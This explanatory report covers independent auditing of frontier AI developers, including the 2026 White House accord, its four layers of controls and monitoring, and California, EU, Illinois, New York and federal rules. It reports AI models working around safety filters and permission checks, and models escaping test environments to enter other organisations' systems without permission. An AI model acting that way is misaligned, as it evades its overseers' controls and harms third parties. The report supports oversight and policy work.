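# Independent Auditors and the Oversight of Frontier AI Models

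## What is an independent audit of a frontier AI developer?

In an independent audit of a frontier AI developer, an outside organisation examines the company's AI models, records and working practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Customers, insurers, governments and the public cannot look inside such a company, so they use the auditor's conclusion to judge how far to trust the company's claims about safety and security. The practice is young, and in September 2026 the journalist Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit.

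### One model, from training to update

Which models count as frontier models changes over time. Laws often define them by the amount of computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them by ability, counting any general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. It defines a developer as a company that trains such a model from scratch or greatly extends one, for instance by training it further or connecting it to tools. This excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model.

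Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, is an example of what there is to audit. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published alongside the model, training began with a mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Further training then shaped the raw model into an assistant whose behaviour fits a written set of values. The engineers saved snapshots of the model during training. They also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that testers could see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

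Anthropic tested the model against its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's written rules for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Anthropic treated the new model as having reached it. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some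 uncertainty, that its model did not reach the higher threshold. The company ran most of the tests itself but also brought in outsiders, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's findings on the automation of AI research agreed with Anthropic's.

Anthropic offers this model as two products. Fable 5.1 is open to anyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) but looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations may use it directly. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found that it worked around safety filters or permission checks to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

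The model was the second of three Anthropic releases in five months. Its predecessor came out on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), and a faster, cheaper successor followed on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's comprehensive August risk report covered the company's models only as of 15 July, so readers had to rely on the system card's account of what had changed in the September release.

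### Five kinds of check

Outsiders can check a developer at any of these points, and the names for their work overlap. Readers can distinguish the checks by asking what the checker examines, against which criteria, and who may rely on the result.

| Check | What the checker examines | Criteria | Who may rely on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What a model can do or tends to do | A benchmark or a danger threshold, sometimes neither | Chiefly the developer; outsiders only if they know how the tester ran it |
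| Red-teaming | Ways to make a model or its safeguards fail | The attacker's goal, with no fixed checklist | Chiefly the developer, who repairs the faults |
| Compliance review | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | The text of the framework | Managers and the board; outsiders as far as the developer discloses the result |
| Audit | The developer's claims, systems and practices | Stated criteria: the company's own policies, the law, industry practice | People outside the company, within the scope and confidence that the auditor states |
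| Certification | A product, process or management system | The requirements of a published standard | Anyone who sees the certificate, for those requirements only |

An audit may contain many evaluations. *Audit Cards* (2025) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a test that someone runs on the model, from an audit, which is the systematic process that an organisation conducts around that test. In one evaluation, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards any score above 0.80 as notable. An auditor would want to know whether the version tested matched the version on sale, why Anthropic set the threshold at 0.80, whether the company left any tests out of its account, and whether it then put in place the protections that its framework requires.

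Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which people or programs attack a model to find out how it fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats it as one part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and recommends using it alongside the other parts. The pairing matters because a red team that finds nothing has shown only that those particular attackers found no failures in the time they had.

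Compliance reviews have a different limitation, since a company can pass one by following a weak framework exactly. Homewood and colleagues distinguish them from adequacy reviews, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough for the risk. They write "review" instead of "audit" because people tend to use "compliance audit" for legal duties, and because audits tend to be more formal and give more assurance.

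Certification is narrower still. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines it as an independent body's written assurance that something meets specific requirements. Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard. This shows customers that the company manages information security in a recognised way, but not how much help Mythos 5.1 would give a virologist. A certificate also does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces from the international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000.

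Not everyone uses the words this way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for checks of the technology and "assurance" for checks of technology and process together, partly because "audit" sounds backward-looking and punitive. A report's title therefore does not reliably show what its writers did.

### Who does the checking

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes three conventional types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products, as Anthropic did for most of its tests. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks a supplier, usually against a contract; a public agency might do this before it buys an AI system. In a third-party audit, an independent body takes on the audit as a specific task, typically under standards set beforehand. Journalists, academics and non-profits have also exposed serious faults in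 AI systems, but *Outsider Oversight* notes that their work is not conventionally considered auditing.

Financial auditing is a familiar example of third-party checking. A company's accountants prepare its statements, an outside firm checks them with access to the books, and investors who will never see the books rely on the firm's opinion. Brundage and colleagues borrow its practice of combining checks on particular claims with a broader look at a company's internal controls. They also draw a warning from what accountants call the expectations gap, in which the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, though the auditor has promised less than that.

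Companies usually hire and pay their own financial auditors. Writers on AI disagree about how to classify an auditor hired this way. Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to audit it. The firm is a third party under the definitions in *Outsider Oversight*, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies it as a second party because it has a contract with the developer. *AI auditing* (2024) classifies it as an internal auditor for the same reason. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) classifies it as an external auditor and reserves "third party" for bodies the company has not hired, such as regulators and journalists.

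*AI auditing* observes that auditors without a contract typically struggle to get the information they need, while the company under audit often selects and pays those who have one. The broad term "outside assessor" covers any organisation independent of the developer that evaluates its models or reviews its safety work, whether or not the work amounts to an audit.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

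Brundage and colleagues published the fullest definition of frontier AI auditing in January 2026. Under their definition, independent experts verify whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification alone would be too easy to pass, because a developer could claim very little, such as only that it thought about safety before a release.

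Under the proposal, auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The proposal excludes slow changes in society, such as the loss of skills as people hand over more of their thinking to AI. Auditors would also use one of four assurance levels to state how much confidence their work supports.

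This was a proposal, and some of its authors worked at METR and Apollo Research, which assess models and so have a stake in the demand for such work. The paper said that, as of December 2025, auditing as it defined the term did not yet exist, and most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. It did, however, count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at its lowest level.

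The argument for auditing the whole company is that an auditor who examines only one part can be right about that part and wrong about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. In the September release, for example, an auditor could infer little from a favourable finding on Fable 5.1 about Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and fewer restrictions, and even less about the helpful-only version. The finding on Fable 5.1 could itself become outdated without any change to the weights, because a developer can alter the instructions, filters and tools around a model at any time. Parts that are safe alone can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm inside a program that chains many small steps together. And if a thief copies the weights, the safeguards on the public product no longer matter. At least two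 frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

An audit should also cover internal use, because a developer may run a model inside the company for months with wider permissions than any customer gets, or may never release it at all. Testing the public product reveals nothing about this. The cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around permission checks became known because Anthropic was monitoring its own internal use and chose to report them. To find out whether there were others, an auditor would need to see the logs and learn who reads them and what happens next. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors examine computing hardware, since records of its use can reveal large, unannounced training runs.

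Auditing a developer takes more time than testing one model and exposes more of the company's secrets. The case for an audit is strongest when the danger is theft or internal use of a model. For a narrower question, such as whether a released chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a good evaluation of the product may be enough.

### Why publication is not enough

Developers cannot let the public judge all the evidence for itself, because some of it is unfit for publication. Detailed accounts of how a model might help someone build a weapon would themselves help that person, and a full description of a company's security would help attackers breach it. Publication could also expose customer data and trade secrets. Anthropic, for example, redacted its August 2026 risk report before releasing it. Members of the public cannot tell whether the missing passages would change the report's conclusion,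 but an auditor who has read them can say whether they would, and whether the company had good reason to remove them, without revealing what they contain.

Other evidence is public but still hard to use. Anthropic's system card for the September release runs to more than 200 pages. It reports that two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it a score of zero. The model also met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens on a test of whether it can design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene synthesis companies. Anthropic adds that the automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not. Few readers could tell which of these results should worry them. Public accounts also tend to omit the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot know whether the company softened or withheld a bad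 result.

Expertise narrows this gap but does not close it. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. The public must also trust the auditor instead of the developer, because outsiders still cannot see the confidential evidence. Publication is therefore still useful because it puts claims on record for an auditor to check, and a published audit report lets others judge how the auditor reached a conclusion.

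### From voluntary testing to wider demands

Before 2025, independent auditing of frontier AI developers consisted mostly of proposals and voluntary tests. In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving third-party auditors privileged, secured access to private information so that they could check developers' claims, though no established techniques for auditing AI existed at the time. Developers later let selected outsiders test some models before release, largely on the developers' own terms. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested models and found problems that the companies then fixed. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 made safety frameworks central, which gave outsiders written promises to check a company against. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning reviews of whether they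 kept their promises. Since then, outsiders have increasingly been asked to vouch for companies as well as test models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers to confirm that an industry slowdown was real, as Krywko reported. In December, AI companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

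## What do outside auditors add to the other controls?

The December promise to hire auditors set a date for a commitment the companies had already made. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House listed in December as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump prefers that name.

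"Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is a one-page document in which each company promises four layers of controls: measures that monitor and limit its models, an internal team that checks those measures, an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The outside auditor adds a second opinion from outside the company's chain of command. This is most useful when it can reveal faults that the company's own staff would miss, or would notice but fail to get fixed. The auditor does not monitor the models from day to day and has no authority to repair them.

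### The incidents behind the accord

Developers often test a model's more dangerous abilities in an isolated computer environment meant to keep it away from other people's systems. In 2026 that separation failed several times. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the environments built for them. The best-known case involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI.

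The Hugging Face case also raised questions about OpenAI's management. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had voiced concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months earlier and that executives had dismissed them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* adds that, according to company emails the newspaper had seen, executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, some people in the company had seen the danger, but their warning did not change what the company did.

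These incidents help explain why the companies promised controls against models that break into other systems or reach them by accident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord, which relies on self-regulation, as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Some of the executives involved had also been calling for slower development of frontier models.

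Nobody has shown that an auditor would have prevented the incidents. An auditor who tested only the finished models would probably have missed both the weak test environments and the ignored warnings. The auditor would have had a better chance by inspecting the environments and interviewing the security staff before the accident.

### What each layer does

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitments for each layer. These commitments are short and leave most of the practical detail to the companies.

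The first layer is "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) during training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as unintended access to other systems. They would draw on test results, logs of the model's actions, and the requests that users and employees send it. The results would be alerts, blocked actions and decisions about who may use the model. The controls can fail unnoticed if, for example, a filter covers the public product but not the version employees use, or an alert goes to an inbox that no one reads.

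The second layer, an internal team, is responsible for finding such gaps. It has the power to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems. The team needs the alerts and logs, along with a description of what the controls are supposed to do, so that it can compare the two. It might send a harmless test action through the monitoring system to see whether an alarm goes off. It then produces a list of faults and a record of repairs.

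The internal team has large advantages over any outsider. It knows the systems, works there all year and can examine a change on the day an engineer makes it. But its members answer to the same company that wants to release the model, and they may share the assumptions of the engineers whose work they check. Managers can also overrule them, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did when their staff raised warnings. The next layer of oversight has to catch the faults the team misses and the ones it reports that go unfixed.

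For the third layer, each company promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The commitment does not define "independent" or set a minimum level of access, so the auditor receives whatever evidence the company agrees to share. The company remains responsible for acting on the assessment.

In a technical report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists three benefits: outsiders can confirm a company's claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise that the company lacks. The Forum is an association of the developers under assessment and recommends such work only "where appropriate", so it has no obvious reason to oversell outside checks. In its account, internal teams carry out the main risk assessment. They first assess what a model can do, then the measures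 that reduce the danger, and outsiders can support either stage.

An auditor's independent methods matter more than simply having a second reviewer. Suppose a company's controls contain 100 faults and the internal team misses 20 of them. If an auditor using separate tests and data also misses a fifth of the faults, and its misses are unrelated to the team's, four faults escape both. If the auditor only reads the team's report and samples the same logs, all 20 may escape, because neither can see what the logs don't record. Real audits fall between these cases because the auditor usually depends on the company for some of the evidence.

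The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives separate reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. If managers tell the committee that a test environment is secure and the auditor reports that it is not, the directors know they must resolve the disagreement. Unlike an auditor, they can then delay a release, pay for repairs or dismiss the managers responsible.

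If the board committee does nothing, there is no fifth layer of control to make up for it. Directors have duties to the company and may accept a risk that outsiders would not. The committee is also the only recipient of the auditor's report named in the four commitments, and none of them requires publication. A company could therefore honour all four while outsiders learned only that it had an auditor.

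### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates, but officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, as Stan reported.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to

- form an internal team to monitor model safety,
- hire an external auditor, and
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

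Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The deadline applies only to hiring the auditor. A company could meet it by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor started work in the spring and reported in the autumn. The agreement sets no date for a first report and no interval between reports. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The pledges were still voluntary when Stan wrote on 6 December.

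The sequence is also awkward because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls to be audited. An auditor who started in early January might have only the company's roadmap to audit against. This could be an advantage if the auditor used the time to tell the company that its draft standards were too weak. But an auditor who helps write the standards later has to judge controls they partly designed, which makes their opinion less independent.

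The description of the auditor's job also changed between the two documents. In September the companies promised an assessment of whether their controls worked. In December they agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds broader and more continuous. The difference may just be loose drafting in a short statement, but it could matter when a company and an auditor negotiate a contract, because watching the models all year is much more work than checking a monitoring system twice a year.

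The only compliance review with a set date is the one by each company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it. Public attention could put some pressure on the companies, since one that hadn't hired an auditor by January would have to explain why when its five co-signatories had. That pressure is strongest for promises that outsiders can easily verify, such as hiring an auditor, and weakest for the quality of the auditor's work.

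### How government testing differs

Governments were testing frontier models before the accord, which raises the question of why private auditors are necessary. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, does similar work. Neither is a regulator, and neither can order a company to hand over a model or stop its release.

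The American government added a second route in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but the signed version allows 30, according to PPC Land. Trump had called off a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The administration worked out the details with the companies over the summer. Under the resulting framework, companies may choose to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

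| | Private auditor under the accord | US testing under the June order | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Whatever the contract with the company provides | None to compel; companies choose to take part | None to compel; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| Secrecy | Report goes to the board committee, with no duty to publish | Confidential framework, with a classified threshold and benchmarks | Publishes some findings and withholds sensitive details |
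| Scope | The company's controls, monitoring and detection | Advanced models shortly before release | Mainly what models can do and how well their safeguards hold |

All three depend on the company's consent, so their powers differ less than one might expect. A government has influence that a private firm lacks, since it can change the law, choose whether to buy the company's products, and start an investigation. A good contract could give a private auditor firmer rights to documents and staff than a government tester gets from a voluntary scheme, though the company can decline to renew it.

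Secrecy can make a test more useful. According to AGORA's summary, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order includes classified benchmarking of AI models. A tester with access to secret intelligence can judge better than any private firm could whether a model would help a particular hostile group do something the group cannot yet do. Secret test questions are also harder for a developer to train a model on, by accident or on purpose.

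But secrecy limits what anyone else can learn from the result. In a 9 September letter to Trump, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the administration to release the framework and develop it in the open. Nolan (2026) had reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that smaller AI companies were unhappy too. If the threshold for testing is secret, outsiders cannot tell which models should have been tested, and a favourable result gives them little reassurance if they do not know what the testers looked for. A private audit under the accord may be just as opaque, but a company and its auditor could choose to publish most of it without declassifying anything.

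The strongest reason for having both government tests and outside audits is that they examine different things. A government test shortly before release examines a nearly finished model. The 2026 incidents happened during the companies' own testing, and a 30-day window before release may open only after much of that testing is over. An auditor of the company's controls could look at how it isolates its test environments, who reads the alerts and what happened to the last warning that a security engineer sent. The auditor might know very little about biological weapons and could reasonably leave that question to government specialists. Neither check can replace the other, because a company's internal monitoring may be broken even if its model does badly on a dangerous task in a government laboratory, and sound monitoring does not make a model's abilities less dangerous.

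### Can an audit make weak controls look strong?

The main objection to auditing is that it may reassure people without good reason. Careful observers place little trust in a company with poor controls and no auditor. If that company hires an auditor who looks at a few easy matters and approves them, customers and politicians may relax, though its controls are no better.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) supports outside assessment in general but takes this danger seriously. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways in which AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI tools used in hiring. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers'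 behaviour much. Those audits were compulsory, so making the accord's audits compulsory would not by itself solve the problem.

The accord is exposed to each of these dangers. Its first layer lists serious risks: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to other systems. But it leaves out harms that people may already suffer from ordinary chatbot use, such as emotional dependence. A parent who hears that an outside auditor has approved an AI company might assume that the auditor looked at how its chatbot responds to teenagers, but nothing in the four layers requires this.

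A deeper weakness of the phrase "operating as intended" is that the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose it designs a monitoring system to check one in every thousand of a model's actions inside the company, and the system does exactly this. An auditor who follows the accord's wording would have to report that the control works, even if a sensible person would want the company to check far more. Compliance reviews have the same weakness. The standards due in January could help, but the companies have promised only "minimum internal standards", and the December agreement gives no outsider the job of approving them.

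The market for audits may make this worse. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors as well as AI companies. Careful audits take longer and cost more, so without rules, careful firms can lose business to careless ones. The writer would gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but the argument is plausible because outsiders who see only that an audit took place cannot tell whether it was done carefully.

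Critics also worry about how companies and governments will use the reassurance that audits provide. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. On this view, audits are harmful if politicians treat them as a reason not to legislate. The accord leaves room for later laws, and the signatories did not agree on how much more was needed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions open.

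Defenders of auditing can reply that false reassurance comes from vague conclusions, which an auditor can avoid by stating exactly what the audit covered and how far the evidence goes. In one imaginary report, the auditor concludes that "the company's safety controls are effective". In another report on the same company, the auditor concludes that in November the monitoring system recorded all of the model's actions in the company's main test environment, and that staff answered 46 of 50 sample alerts within a day. The auditor adds that the audit did not examine two other environments or judge whether a day was fast enough. The second report would reassure a customer much less, but a journalist reading it would know to ask about the other environments and the response time, and the company would find it harder to claim approval for things that the auditor never saw.

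This is a good reply, but it depends on two conditions that the accord does not secure. One is that the auditor must be free to describe the audit's limits honestly. The Center for Democracy & Technology's earlier report *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that outsiders need to work without constraints on what they investigate or how they describe their findings. If the company sets a narrow scope, the auditor can at least say so, unless the company also controls the report's wording.

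People who rely on the audit's conclusion also need to know its limits. Customers who read only a press release about a "successful independent audit" won't learn that the auditor skipped two environments, though a board committee that reads the whole report will. A company that wants public credit for its audit should therefore publish the scope and limits along with the result, even when the detailed evidence has to stay secret. Until companies do this, hiring an auditor is weak evidence that a company's controls work.

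## Which audits does the law require?

As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has enacted such a requirement, but it does not take effect until 2028. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside checks now, because a code of practice under its AI Act calls for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models. Unlike the White House accord, a law can specify what the auditor examines, require the company to publish the result and penalise a company that skips the audit.

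Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The template defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Two bills, A11636 in New York and the FRONTIER Act in Congress, would add further checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check AI developers.

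| Rule and status | Who is covered | Outside check | How often | Who sees the report | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: in force | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | None required | n/a | n/a | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice: in force | Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Outside evaluation of the model, for companies that signed the code, with exceptions | For each new model, unless an exception applies | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
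| New York RAISE Act: enacted, in force from January 2027 | Much as in California | None required | n/a | n/a | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315: enacted, audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules | Yearly | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
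| New York A11636: bill | Large developers under the RAISE Act | Compliance with the framework, and whether the framework is clear enough to check | Yearly | State officials may inspect all of it; the public gets a summary | As under the RAISE Act |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit: bill | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the company's own framework | Yearly | The public, with redactions; the Commerce Department in full | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
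| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment: bill | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the company reduces catastrophic risk enough | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | The company and the Commerce Department in full; the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

### Rules in force in California and Europe

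SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts frontier companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the relevant expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The state gets its information from incident reports, companies' summaries of the risks of using models internally, and legally protected whistleblowers.

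This arrangement does not include an outside auditor. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but a company could apparently comply by saying that it seldom uses them. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California has started to prepare for auditors with SB 813, on standards, and AB 1405, on registration, while Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing.

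The European rules cover more models, because their threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is a tenth of the American one. The AI Act requires the companies behind these models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act lets a company do its own testing, but the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 calls for outside testing. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

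Companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already passed an assessment. They may also skip it if they look for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and find no one qualified. In that case, they must take account of the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

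Both exceptions are reasonable, since repeating every test on a barely changed model would waste scarce experts' time. They also give the company considerable discretion, because it is the first to judge whether its new model resembles the old one and whether any applicant is qualified. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the company's report and can question those judgements. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Even so, the European rules call for an evaluation of the model but do not require an annual audit of the company.

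### Illinois and New York

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement takes effect a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York law has an equivalent requirement.

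As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor a fairly broad job. The auditor checks whether the company has published a framework covering ten subjects and whether it follows that framework. The subjects include security for unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. The auditor also checks whether the company published the required reports on new models, sent the state regular summaries of internal risks, and avoided materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

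The audit report must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial stake in the other, and the company may not tie the auditor's fee to the result.

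Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets, security details and material that could endanger the public, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and any access they request is subject to the same redactions. This is a weakness because the officials who enforce the law may be unable to see the passages that would help them judge whether the company removed too much.

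The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done and failing to follow the company's own framework. An unfavourable report therefore carries no fine in itself, but it could give the attorney general evidence for a case. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

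The first results may also take a while. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that week would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The law sets no deadline for the first report, so a company that hired its auditor late in 2028 might not publish any results until 2029.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires no audit. A11636, a bill in the New York State Assembly (2026), would require one each year. The auditor, which the bill calls a third-party verifier, would list any failure to follow the company's framework and identify where the framework is too vague to check. It would also judge whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements conflicted with the audit's findings.

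A11636 is stronger than the Illinois law in three respects. The verifier would publish the summary itself, which makes it harder for the company to make the findings look better than they are. State officials could inspect the whole report without redactions. From 2029, companies could use only state-accredited verifiers. But the bill was introduced on 29 July, late in a two-year legislative session that ends this month. If it does not pass by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

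### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to write the detailed rules and license IVOs.

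The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a published framework and an annual compliance audit. Very large developers would need all of this and an IVO.

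Both higher tiers depend on revenue and spending together over three years, whereas the Illinois test uses only the previous year's revenue. Illinois would not require an audit of a young company that earns $100 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI, but the FRONTIER Act would require a compliance audit, though no IVO. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so escape both tiers. King would let either revenue or spending alone trigger the IVO requirement.

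The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and repairs reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including the risk from models that only employees use. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

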